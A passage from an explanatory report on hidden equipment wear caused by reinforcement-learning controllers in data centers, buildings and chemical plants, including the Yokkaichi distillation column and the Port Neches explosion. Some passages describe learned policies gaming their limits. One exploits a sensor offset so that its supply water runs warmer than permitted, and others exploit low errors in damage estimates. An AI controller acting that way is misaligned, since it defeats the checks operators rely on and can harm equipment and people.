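Limits on temperature swings are less common. CoolAir, an earlier controller for data centers cooled by outdoor air, keeps both the average supply temperature and its variation within set ranges, without reinforcement learning. The results of Zhan and colleagues are mildly encouraging. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C under PID control but stayed close to 30 °C under the policy. However, a distribution of temperatures does not show how many swings occurred, and fatigue depends heavily on that number. The two clusters could come from hundreds of swings or from one slow shift during the fortnight. The temperature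 record in its original order would show which occurred. Air temperature is also only part of the cause of fatigue, since a chip heats and cools with its own workload.

### Humidity and corrosion

Humidity does little harm to servers in clean air. Outdoor air, however, carries fine particles and gases such as sulfur dioxide, which take up water and form corrosive pastes and acids above a certain *relative humidity* (the moisture in the air as a percentage of the most it can hold at that temperature). For many contaminants, the threshold is about 65%. The corrosion thins the metal on circuit boards and can cause short circuits.

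This section takes its failure data from Le and colleagues rather than from the original studies. A 2016 study of Microsoft data centers cooled by outdoor air found that disk failures correlated about ten times as strongly with relative humidity as with temperature. Those disks are now a decade out of date, and the correlation may reflect other differences between the sites. An experiment on zinc supports the corrosion mechanism more directly. With the same concentration of sulfur dioxide, the metal corroded about nine times as fast at 95% humidity as at 75%.

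In Singapore, outdoor air averages about 70% relative humidity and approaches 100% around rainfall. Drying it by cooling and reheating takes a lot of energy, so Le and colleagues mix in some of the hot air leaving the servers. This lowers the relative humidity because warmer air can hold more moisture. For example, air at 25 °C and 95% relative humidity drops to 65% when it warms to about 31.5 °C.

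The extra 6.5 °C greatly reduces corrosion but raises heat-related failures, by about a fifth if the failure rate rises smoothly between the two ASHRAE figures. The trade looks worthwhile, but the comparison is rough because the failure figure is for whole servers and the corrosion figure is for a strip of zinc.

The learned controller sets the airflow, the share of recirculated air and the amount of cooling. It minimizes energy use subject to limits on the temperature and humidity of the supply air. The first version subtracted fixed penalties for exceeding them, and could end up minimizing only the energy or only the penalties. The second adjusts the weight λ of the humidity penalty during training:

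λ(k+1) = λ(k) + η · (average humidity − limit)

with λ never below zero and η a small step size. The average covers a recent window of time. In simulations driven by data from the test facility, this version saved more energy and exceeded the limits less than the first version, a simple switching rule or MPC.

The update uses average humidity, so it can miss hidden damage. If the air spends half of the window at 50% and half at 80%, the average is exactly 65% and the weight does not increase, even though the dry half does not undo the corrosion from the humid half. Averaging the excess over the limit would fix this, because dry hours would count as zero. The evaluation covers only temperature, humidity and energy in simulation, so it cannot show whether servers corrode less.

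In ordinary operation, Meta's data centers allow relative humidity of up to 80%, well above the 65% threshold. Whether this matters at a given site depends on the outdoor air and the filters. An operator can find out by exposing small metal samples, called coupons, in the server room (covered in a later section); humidity sensors cannot replace this test.

### Coolant in liquid-cooled computers

Liquid cooling replaces the problem of humid air with problems of coolant chemistry. The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee circulates a half-and-half mixture of ethylene glycol and water through its 74 computer cabinets. Heat exchangers transfer the heat to a loop of pure water, and a second set transfers it to the cooling tower water.

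Additives in a glycol coolant protect the metal, but they run out. Heat and oxygen slowly turn glycol into acids, which make the coolant corrosive. Corrosion products, and bacteria in loops with little glycol, can block the narrow channels that cool the processors. The proxies are temperature, flow and pressure. A blocked channel eventually changes the flow or heats a chip, but acidic coolant at the right temperature gives the same readings as fresh coolant. Detecting this change requires a laboratory test of a sample, or a dedicated sensor for acidity or conductivity.

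Jadhav and Liu built a simulation of Frontier's water loops and checked it against a year of operating data. The data include temperatures, flows, heat loads and power, but not coolant chemistry. Using conventional optimization instead of reinforcement learning, they found that the pumps moved 2.9 times as much water as the temperature limits required. Reducing the flow saved 20.4% of the cooling energy in simulation, and adjusting the water temperature as well saved 30.1%.

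Most of that excess flow is probably waste, since the pumps run at fixed speeds that change only with the season. But slow water lets particles settle and deposits build up, so part of the excess may have kept the pipes and heat exchangers clean. A simulation of heat and flow cannot show how much of it did. An operator who lowers the flow should do it in stages and watch whether the heat exchangers become less effective.

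When they limited how quickly the pumps and other equipment could change, the saving fell only from 30.1% to 27.8%. If this holds for real plants, designers of any controller have little reason to leave such limits out, even if they don't know exactly how much wear the limits prevent.

### Condensation and mold in buildings

In an office or an apartment, the hidden damage can be in the walls. Water condenses on any surface colder than the *dew point*, the temperature at which the air can no longer hold its moisture. In a room at 24 °C and 50% relative humidity, the dew point is about 13 °C, so an air duct whose surface is at 14 °C stays dry. At 60% humidity, the dew point rises to nearly 16 °C and water condenses on the same duct. The thermostat reads 24 °C in both cases. Mold grows where materials stay damp for long enough, often out of sight behind panels or inside ducts.

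A policy rewarded for saving energy tends to make this more likely, because chillers use less electricity when they make warmer water, and warmer coils remove less moisture from the air. Luo and colleagues' controller at times raised the supply water to its upper limit of 45 °F (7 °C). In humid weather, that limit also helps keep the building dry.

A sensor error can loosen such a limit without anyone noticing. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, to which the limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. But if the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water leaving the chiller is warmer than the limit permits.

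In the trials, occupants reportedly stayed equally comfortable, judged by limits the building managers had set. Comfort is a weak guide to mold risk because people hardly notice humidity high enough to wet a cold duct. Humidity sensors in the rooms and a limit on dew point would protect the building more directly than a limit on water temperature. The dew point has to stay below the temperature of the coldest exposed surface, which someone has to locate.

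## Running chemical plants

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan. It moves the valves itself and has worked there for more than four years, far longer than most of the cooling trials in the previous section. Its published results cover energy, product quality and stability but, like those of the cooling trials, not the condition of the equipment.

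### The column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials uses the column to purify butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tires, seals and hoses. A heat exchanger called the *reboiler* boils the liquid at the foot of a distillation column. Components with lower boiling points rise as vapor while the others run back down. Butadiene arrives mixed with hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature, so purifying it takes a lot of heat. At Yokkaichi, waste heat supplies part of that heat and steam supplies the rest.

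The operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had tried to automate the job with the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run its control loops, alarms and operator screens. They had also tried advanced process control, the industry's term for MPC and similar methods. Neither attempt succeeded, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

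Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked, so it looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment. That was sensible, but it means the published savings are all relative to manual control. A comparison with a model predictive controller built from the same simulator would show how much of the gain comes from learning rather than from automation alone.

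### The FKDPP algorithm

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Each part of the name describes a way to learn from few trials.

*Dynamic policy programming* trains the policy in rounds and discourages large changes from one round to the next. It replaces the reward r with

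r − (1/η) · log( π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, π_old is the policy from the previous round, and η is a positive constant. If the new policy chooses an action much more often than the old one did, the logarithm is large and the action has to earn correspondingly more reward. A few misleading samples therefore cannot change the policy much.

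The *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two states are, so the algorithm can estimate the value of an action in a new state from similar states it has already visited. *Factorial* means that the policy has a separate factor for each valve. If ten valves can each open a little, close a little or stay put, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but ten separate factors need only 30 probabilities per state. The reduction is trivial for the two valves at Yokkaichi (from 9 to 6), but it matters for controlling larger parts of a plant.

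The penalty on change applies only between training rounds. The reward and any separate limits determine how closely the finished policy follows what the operators did, and how far and how often it moves the valves. In a statement that Yokogawa (2023) published, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The stated goals at Yokkaichi are a steady level, good product and high use of waste heat. If the reward includes only those goals, it does not penalize valve wear or fouling.

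### From simulator to closed loop

Before the Yokkaichi project, Yokogawa tried FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of a whole plant in 2020. The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the Japanese government. Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe its stages.

Engineers built a dynamic simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the policy on it. They then reviewed the policy against live data and past operating records, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They checked whether the column would stay stable and whether veteran operators agreed with the policy's instructions. When the policy's behavior was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it.

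For the next six months the policy ran in advisory mode. It recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers closed the loop only after this period, so that the policy's commands reached the valves without an operator entering them. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off at any time.

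These stages test control well but are a weaker test for hidden damage, since a veteran operator can judge whether a valve setting will upset the level but probably not whether it will foul a heat exchanger two years later. The operators told Yokogawa that the policy sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of, and that it can work both valves at once, which a person cannot. During the first weeks of closed-loop control, several of them phoned their managers to ask whether they could stop it. They have since become comfortable with it and try to learn from its moves. The savings may well come from these unfamiliar moves, but the moves also take the column into conditions where the plant has the least experience of wear.

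### Four years of results

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. There was no manual takeover and no off-spec product. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times in that period. (A later section covers what a trial of this length can detect.)

The policy resumed control after a scheduled shutdown and ran for most of the following year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between seasons, and the feed composition changed from day to day. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. In 2026, Sakura reported that it had been used for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

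The best-known figure is a 40% reduction in steam. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The column may also use steam for other purposes. If maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, for example, total use would fall by 10%.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the policy needed retraining. Its 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that began operating after the shutdown in April 2022. Both can be true if the new version was a small refinement. Anyone planning a similar project should note the difference, because a policy that needs retraining after each shutdown also needs retesting.

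All of this evidence comes from the operator and the vendor. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the interviews with operators are on Yokogawa's website. Both companies gain from a success story, which is a reason for some caution about the percentages. The four years of use are more persuasive, since a plant is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller on a column that long. But "model-related problems" is a narrow category. A worn valve or a fouled reboiler would normally count as a maintenance problem, even if the policy had caused it.

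The policy may even have reduced some kinds of wear. Waste heat usually arrives at a lower temperature than steam, and cooler surfaces tend to foul more slowly. A steadier column also puts its equipment through fewer temperature swings. But the policy holds the level within 5% of its target, and the operators would like to get within about 2%. That generally takes more valve movement, the same trade-off between tracking and wear that Kwon and colleagues found in pumped hydropower.

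### A standard function since November 2026

In the 2022 trial, the policy controlled the valves through software that connected it to CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's distributed control system. In February 2023, Yokogawa began offering FKDPP as a service on edge controllers, which are small industrial computers installed near the equipment. In both cases, the policy supplemented the control system.

On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa started selling CENTUM R7.02, which includes AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA, a site whose articles are written by AI agents and not reviewed by a person before publication, reports in *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) that an "AI control block" now runs inside the field control station, which also executes the plant's PID loops. The block computes commands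 from a model trained with FKDPP, and operators watch it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so the new version could make learned control available to many more plants, though it is unclear how many will use it. The block only runs a finished model, so a plant still has to build a simulator, train the policy and review its behavior, which took about a year and a half at Yokkaichi. Easier installation may tempt some plants to shorten the review.

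R7.02 also includes a *soft sensor*, a model that estimates an unmeasured quantity from measured ones. It calculates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each reading contributed. A soft sensor could in principle estimate damage too, but the training data would be much harder to get. A laboratory can analyze the product several times a day, whereas inspectors may measure a pipe wall's thickness only a few times in a decade.

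### Other plants

Plants announced as "autonomous" use several different technologies. Only some use reinforcement learning, and some leave the final decision to an operator.

| Plant or product | Reinforcement learning? | Who acts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | Yes | Policy, closed loop | 40% less steam for holding the level |
| Aramco, Fadhili gas plant | Yes | Policies, closed loop | 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
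| Borouge, Ruwais complex | Not identified as such | Software recommends and makes some decisions | Potential gains in efficiency and reliability |
| Evonik Oxeno, 1-butene production | No | Operator, advisory | About 6% less steam per unit of product |
| RLCore, water treatment | Yes | Software alongside existing controls | 15% to 25% less chemicals and energy |
| DeepThermal, coal-fired boilers | Yes, offline | Mainly the operator, it seems | Better combustion efficiency |

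The deployment most similar to Yokkaichi is at Aramco's gas plant in Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated FKDPP policies control the plant's acid gas removal. In this process, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out. Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. The reported savings were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

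Using less amine can also affect corrosion. An amine solution generally becomes more corrosive as it carries more acid gas, so plants limit the *loading*, the amount of acid gas per unit of amine. If a plant removes the same amount of gas with 10–15% less circulating solution, each unit of amine has to pick up 11–18% more gas. A pickup of 0.40 moles of gas per mole of amine would rise to between 0.44 and 0.47. Slower flow also reduces erosion of the pipes, so the net effect is uncertain. The reported saving in amine "usage" may mean less circulation or fewer top-ups of fresh amine, and only less circulation raises the loading. At Fadhili, nobody has reported corrosion from the new controller, but wall thickness in the pipes that carry loaded amine is an obvious thing to check.

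The Borouge project at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi aims instead to detect abnormal situations and either advise the operator or act on the operator's behalf. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept using Honeywell's software. Honeywell refers to AI models and agents, which could mean many methods.

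Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS helps operators in Marl and Antwerp separate 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, a separation much like the one at Yokkaichi. Evonik says engineers ran more than a million simulations of the process and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The software does not learn by reinforcement; it uses these models to find an efficient operating point within seconds and recommends it to the operator, who makes the decision.

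Evonik attributes part of the potential saving to reducing the safety margins that operators traditionally keep to protect product quality. If such a margin also kept a reboiler cooler or a column further from flooding, reducing it also removes some protection from the equipment.

Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* reports on a water treatment product that keeps learning while it runs. The savings in the table are the vendor's figures, not measurements from a named plant. Continual learning complicates any check for wear, because the policy may behave differently months after an engineer inspects it.

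For boilers, the best-known example is DeepThermal, which learned from the logs of coal-fired power stations and went into use at four plants in China. Burners get more air than they strictly need, and the surplus carries heat up the chimney, so reducing it saves fuel. Operators watch the oxygen and carbon monoxide in the exhaust to make sure the fuel still burns completely. But the exhaust reading is an average, so it can show 3% oxygen while the gas beside one wall contains almost none. Sulfur compounds in such gas corrode the steel tubes that line the furnace.

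### Damage behind a steady reading

Operators can clean, repair or replace most damaged parts of a chemical plant, unlike those of a battery. The rate of damage still determines how often the plant has to stop and whether operators find the damage before something breaks. They usually control each kind of damage indirectly, by setting a limit on a related measurement. For each kind, at least one energy-saving action can speed up the damage while the measurement stays within its limit.

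| Damage | What plants usually limit | Action that saves energy but can speed the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling of heat exchangers | Outlet temperature, pressure drop | Pumping liquid more slowly, so that solids settle and the heated wall gets hotter |
| Corrosion | Temperature and acidity of the main stream | Cooling exhaust gas further to recover heat, so that acid condenses on the coldest metal |
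| Creep in furnace tubes | Outlet temperature, tube temperature at a few points | Giving burners less surplus air, which makes flames hotter and can lengthen them |
| Coking in furnace tubes | Outlet temperature, pressure drop | Mixing less steam into the feed, so that it spends longer in the hot tubes |
| Catalyst ageing | Reactor temperature, product quality | Recirculating less hydrogen in a refinery reactor, so that more carbon settles on the catalyst |

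In several of these cases the controller itself hides the damage, because its job is to keep the reading constant. Fouling is the simplest example. The heat that passes through each square meter of an exchanger is

q = U · ΔT, with 1/U = 1/U_clean + R

where ΔT is the temperature difference between the two sides, U measures how easily heat passes, U_clean is its value without deposits, and R is the resistance of the deposit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U_clean is 1,000 W/(m²·K) and that a deposit adds a resistance of 0.0002 m²·K/W. Then 1/U rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012, and the same heat flow needs a temperature difference of 36 °C instead of 30 °C. The controller supplies the difference by opening the steam valve further. The product leaves at the same temperature as before, so the limited reading shows nothing. The valve position does show the change, and an engineer who plots it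 over several months can see the fouling develop. In a reboiler that handles a reactive liquid, the hotter surface may also foul faster.

*Creep* is the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, and it eventually splits the tubes in which a furnace heats oil or gas. Engineers often estimate the time to rupture with the Larson–Miller parameter,

P = T · (20 + log₁₀ t)

where T is the metal's absolute temperature and t is the time to rupture in hours. At a given stress, P is roughly constant for a given alloy. A tube that would last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at 600 °C has P = 873 × 25 = 21,825. At 610 °C the formula gives about 52,000 hours, and at 620 °C about 28,000. An extra 10 °C halves the tube's life. Thermometers cover only a few spots on the tubes, and a longer flame can heat the metal between them by that much without changing the average.

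*Coking* speeds up creep. When oil or gas gets too hot, some of it breaks down and leaves solid carbon, called coke, on the inside of the tube. The coke insulates the metal from the cooler fluid, so the metal must get hotter to deliver the same heat. The extra temperature is the heat flow per square meter times the coke's thickness, divided by its conductivity. At a heat flow of 40,000 W/m², one millimeter of coke with a conductivity of 4 W/(m·K) makes the metal 10 °C hotter. A controller that holds the outlet temperature would raise the firing to compensate, and by the creep formula each millimeter of coke would halve the tube's remaining life. Operators can burn the coke out during a shutdown, but that does not reverse the creep.

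Catalysts age in a similar feedback loop. As a catalyst loses activity, a controller that maintains product quality raises the reactor temperature to compensate. For a reaction with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol at 350 °C, compensating for losing half the activity takes a rise of about 23 °C. If the ageing process has twice that activation energy, the same rise makes it four times as fast. Refineries plan a catalyst's life around a gradual temperature rise. A policy that saves compressor power by recirculating less hydrogen could use up the planned rise early, and every reading would stay within its limits until the reactor reached its maximum temperature.

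### The explosion at Port Neches

Fouling in a butadiene plant can cause much greater harm than lost efficiency. In November 2019, a pipe burst at the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, which produced the same chemical as the Yokkaichi column. The damage had grown for months without affecting the readings that operators used to run the unit. No learning controller was involved, and there are no reports of anything similar at ENEOS Materials.

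The damage came from a solid called *popcorn polymer*. When oxygen gets into a butadiene unit, it reacts with butadiene to form peroxides, which react with more butadiene to form hard, porous lumps. *Fires and Explosions at TPC Group Port Neches Operations Facility* (2020), an update from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, explains that strain inside the polymer breaks it into pieces that act as new seeds. The polymer therefore grows exponentially and can create enough pressure to crack steel. Popcorn polymer had burst a pipe at a French plant in 2000, and a pump's suction pipe had ruptured at Port Neches in 1999 under an earlier owner.

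In 2019 the polymer grew in a *dead leg*, a section of pipe that is open to the process but has no flow through it. TPC had shut down a pump that normally moved liquid between the two final distillation columns, and the pipe leading to it stayed full of butadiene. The CSB first said the polymer had grown for at least 82 days, and later gave the period as 114 days.

The unit was reportedly operating normally on the night of the accident. The plotted liquid level in the column stayed at its operating value until the pipe burst at 12:54 a.m., then fell to zero within a minute. About 6,000 gallons (23,000 liters) of liquid, mostly butadiene, escaped, and the vapor exploded two minutes later. One aim of the policy at Yokkaichi is to keep the column level steady, but the steady level at Port Neches did not show what was happening in the dead leg.

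In laboratory tests, samples of polymer that TPC had collected from temporary filters elsewhere in the unit gained between 5% and 19% in weight over six days. At those rates, a lump would grow to between 2.5 and 27 times its original weight in 114 days. The polymer in the dead leg may have grown at a different rate, but the range shows how much the growth depends on a rate that nobody was measuring. Most wear depends on how the equipment runs, but this polymer promoted its own growth in a pipe that was not in use, so running the column gently would not have stopped it.

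The sensors did not detect the danger, but staff had seen some signs of it. In September 2019, workers pulled a reboiler's tube bundle out of the same unit and found polymer on it. An employee noted that its relief valve "was plugged solid with popcorn and polymer". According to CSB (2022), a 2016 hazard review had recommended flushing the pipes of out-of-service equipment every month, but TPC never did so. Its procedure for dead legs did not identify the one that burst. The company also lacked adequate policies for deciding when there was enough polymer to shut the unit down and clean it.

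The explosion injured three workers on the site and destroyed the butadiene unit. Officials ordered everyone within four miles to evacuate, and the fires burned for more than a month. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) puts the property damage at $450 million on the site and $153 million outside it.

A policy could create the same hazard if it chose which pumps run, as Luo and colleagues' building controller did. A reward for saving electricity would favor leaving a spare pump idle, and limits on level, temperature and pressure would not prevent this. In butadiene service, the plant would have to limit how long the policy could leave any pipe without flow, or not let it choose the pumps. The policy at Yokkaichi, as described, adjusts only two valves.

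### What would show wear

The published results from Yokkaichi and Fadhili describe production in detail. Yokogawa's account of the 35-day run covers human intervention, quality, yield, energy, cost, time and safety, and its 2023 announcement adds stability through the seasons and the model's robustness. The companies set out to test whether a learned policy could control a real plant at all, and these results answer that question. They do not show whether the policies helped or harmed the equipment, and neither do the results from the other deployments above.

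The records that would answer it are mostly ordinary maintenance data:

| Equipment | What to compare before and after the policy took over |
|---|---|
| Control valves | Total travel and number of reversals per day; repairs |
| Reboilers and other heat exchangers | Heat transfer for the same flow; time between cleanings; weight of deposits removed |
| Pipes and vessels | Wall thickness at the same points; weight loss of metal test samples |
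| Furnace tubes | Highest metal temperature; diameter, which grows with creep; time between coke removals |
| Catalysts | Temperature needed for the same conversion at the same age |
| Butadiene units | Polymer caught in filters; days each pipe has gone without flow |

Valve travel is the easiest to obtain, because the DCS can log every command. Within days, it would show whether the policy's unusual moves add up to more movement than the operators' adjustments. It measures use rather than damage, but a large increase would be a reason to inspect the valves early. Heat transfer takes months to show a trend and needs correcting for changes in flow and feed. Wall thickness may take several years, because the error of many field measurements is larger than the 0.1 mm a pipe might lose between annual inspections.

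As with Google's historical baseline, a before-and-after difference would not prove that the policy was the cause, because ENEOS Materials also modified the plant during a shutdown. A similar column that stayed under manual control would be a useful comparison, if the company has one. Even without one, four years of operation and several shutdowns should be enough to show a large change in how often the reboiler needs cleaning. ENEOS Materials probably already has the cleaning records, including some from before 2022.

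## Designing a controller that accounts for damage

Maintenance records show wear after it has happened, but a designer can reduce it in advance by changing the policy's limits, its reward, its inputs or the checks on its outputs. All but the simplest changes need an estimate, ĝ, of the damage g that one step adds. This estimate is usually the weakest part of the design.

### Tighter limits and limits on movement

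The simplest choice is to lower a limit until equipment running constantly at that limit still reaches its intended life, as with the 76 °C limit in the earlier heat-ageing example. The designer needs to know only the damage rate at the limit, but the policy can no longer make short excursions above it that the equipment could have tolerated.

Disturbances can push a reading past the value a policy aims for, so the policy needs a further margin. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) set this margin by simulation in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*. They run the policy many times with random disturbances, count the share of runs that break the limit at any point, and adjust the margin until that share is acceptably small. A neural network predicts the worst violation from the present step to the end of the run, so the policy avoids actions that are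 harmless now but lead to a violation later. This method controls violations much more firmly than a penalty or a limit on the average. But the margin only allows for scatter in the reading, and it does not help if the limit itself is too high for the equipment to last as long as it should.

Limits on movement protect parts that wear by moving. They work best in pairs, with one limit on each movement and another on the total. The two-hour switching rule in the DeepMind trials still allowed 12 chiller starts a day. A chiller designed for four a day could have a second limit of 28 starts in any seven days, which would allow more than four on some days but keep the average at or below four. A valve needs a limit on total daily travel as well as on the size of each step.

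The policy also needs the number of starts left as an input. Without it, the policy acts the same way whether twenty starts are left or none, and it may run out of starts in the middle of a hot week.

These limits are cheap, and an operator can check them from ordinary logs. They fail when nobody has thought of the part that wears.

### A limit on estimated damage

A soft sensor lets the designer put the limit closer to the damage itself. The simplest version adds up the damage formula,

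D̂(t+1) = D̂(t) + ĝ(y(t), a(t))

where D̂ is the estimated damage so far. Errors in ĝ accumulate, so the estimate needs occasional correction. When an inspection gives a measured value m, a Kalman filter updates the estimate by

D̂ ← D̂ + K · (m − D̂), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the formula gives 10% damage with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an inspection gives 14% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then K = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the new estimate is 11.4% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The filter assumes that errors average out to zero. If every inspection finds more damage than the estimate, the engineer has to correct ĝ too, or the estimate will drift again. (Filtering a noisy state of health helped in the battery study by Yuan and colleagues, but it cannot remove a constant bias.)

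One wind farm study trained controllers with a limit on estimated fatigue load. Turning a turbine slightly out of the wind steers its wake away from the turbines behind it. This can raise the farm's total power, but it also changes the fatigue loads on the blades. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a separate policy for each of three simulated turbines. A neural network estimated the fatigue load at the blade roots from the turbine's angle and from wind speed and turbulence in four sectors of the rotor. The reward included a penalty whenever the highest load in the farm exceeded the highest load under the ordinary controller by more than 10%, 20% or 30%.

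In a 50-minute test with turbulence not used in training, the 20% and 30% policies raised loads less than an unconstrained policy. Under the 10% policy, the load increase fluctuated around the cap and sometimes exceeded it. This policy also produced more power than the 20% policy, so comparing the two on power alone would have favored the one that exceeded its cap. The test used one policy per cap and one sample of turbulence, too few to show how often violations occur.

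The caps also allow damage to rise by much more than the load. They apply to the *damage equivalent load*, the size of a steady load cycle that would cause the same fatigue as the varying real load. Damage grows with a power of this load, and Requate, Meyer and Hofmann (2023), in *From wind conditions to operational strategy*, use an exponent of 10 for blades. A load 10% higher then does 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the damage, and a load 30% higher does almost 14 times the damage. The farm would not run at its cap in every wind, so the effect on a real blade's life would be smaller. But a designer who wants at most 10% more damage has to cap the load increase at about 1%.

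### How a policy exploits errors in the estimate

Suppose that 100 ways of running a plant all do the same damage, and that the estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the 100 estimates will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 50%, too low. A policy trained to minimize estimated damage will tend to choose that option, even though it does as much damage as the others. An estimator can be accurate on old operating data and still badly wrong about the actions a new policy chooses.

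Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with estimated rewards. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that standard training takes the maximum over estimated values, including those of actions that never occur in the data. Some of those values are too high by chance, so the policy learns to pursue rewards that don't exist.

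The usual remedy is an uncertainty margin. Instead of limiting ĝ, the designer limits

ĝ + k · σ

where σ is the estimate's standard deviation, often taken from the disagreement among several models, and k sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose one action has an estimated damage of 1.0 ± 0.1 and another has 0.6 ± 0.5. With k = 2, they score 1.2 and 1.6, so the action that looked gentler now looks worse. The policy loses some good actions that the data barely cover, but it stops gaining from ignorance.

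A margin cannot correct an error that all the models share. The wind farm estimator averages its inputs over ten minutes, and Åstrand and colleagues acknowledge that this may filter out the effect of a turbine swinging back and forth. If so, every network with the same averaged inputs would miss the damage from swinging. To catch such errors, a designer can reserve a second estimator for checking. *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski, 2014) compares several candidates, including rainflow counting and spectral methods. Åstrand and colleagues suggest rainflow counting for evaluation.

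### A price on damage

For equipment that the owner can safely replace, the designer can charge for damage in the reward:

r = −(energy cost) − C · ĝ

C is the full cost of reaching the end of life, where damage equals 1. The tank's pump has a $10,000 motor that lasts 50,000 starts, so the price per start is $0.20. At that price, the policy keeps cycling the pump if cycling saves $40 a day and stops if it saves only $15, as the owner would want. C should also include labor and lost production. If replacing the motor stops the plant for a day at a cost of $15,000, the price rises to $0.50 per start and cycling loses money in both cases.

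Charging for damage as it happens also solves most of the discounting problem. A $0.20 charge in the same step as the start is discounted by almost the same factor as the electricity savings over the next few minutes, so even a policy with a short horizon can weigh them correctly. If damage today speeds up damage later, as coke does in furnace tubes, the charge has to include the later damage too.

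For long-lived equipment, the right price for damage also depends on interest. An owner who always replaces a part at the end of its life loses more from a given amount of damage to an old part than to a new one, because the next replacement is closer. With a 15-year life and 6% interest, the right price per unit of damage rises from about 0.6 times the replacement cost when the part is new to about 1.5 times at the end of its life.

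Penalizing damage in the reward does not guarantee any particular lifetime. If electricity becomes three times as expensive, the policy will allow more wear to save electricity. That trade-off is sensible for a pump, but a pressure vessel needs a firm limit on damage because its failure could kill people. A policy may also learn to avoid the penalty by doing less work, so the reward for the work must be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

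### Lifetimes in other equipment

The best physical test of a reward that accounts for damage comes from robotics. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a 2 kg object and open a door with 3D-printed plastic tools. Their team includes Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who stressed reward design at Yokkaichi. After each simulated attempt, they calculated the stresses inside the tool, counted the stress cycles with the rainflow method and used Miner's rule to estimate the tool's remaining life. The reward included a bonus for longer tool life only if the policy completed the task, because otherwise the policy could have preserved the tool by not using it.

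They then ran the policies on a real robot until the tools broke, with three trials for each entry below.

| Task | Uses with the ordinary policy | Uses with the life bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The "over" figures are cases in which Wu and colleagues stopped before the tool broke. The improvement is large and occurs in all four cases, which is strong evidence that an imperfect damage estimate can still help. The size of the effect was much harder to predict. For opening the door with tool 2, the simulation gave a life 6.5 times as long, but the real tool lasted only 1.6 times as long. (The real tools had small notches to make them fail sooner, which may explain part of the gap.)

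Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler proxy in simulation, minimizing the torque at the robot's wrist. This lengthened the life of three of the four tools but did poorly on the fourth, because some contact points with low torque put the most stress on its weakest part.

The method continually rescales the life bonus to the range of lifetimes in the last 500 successful attempts. This steadies the training, but the bonus loses one advantage of a price because it no longer corresponds to an amount of money.

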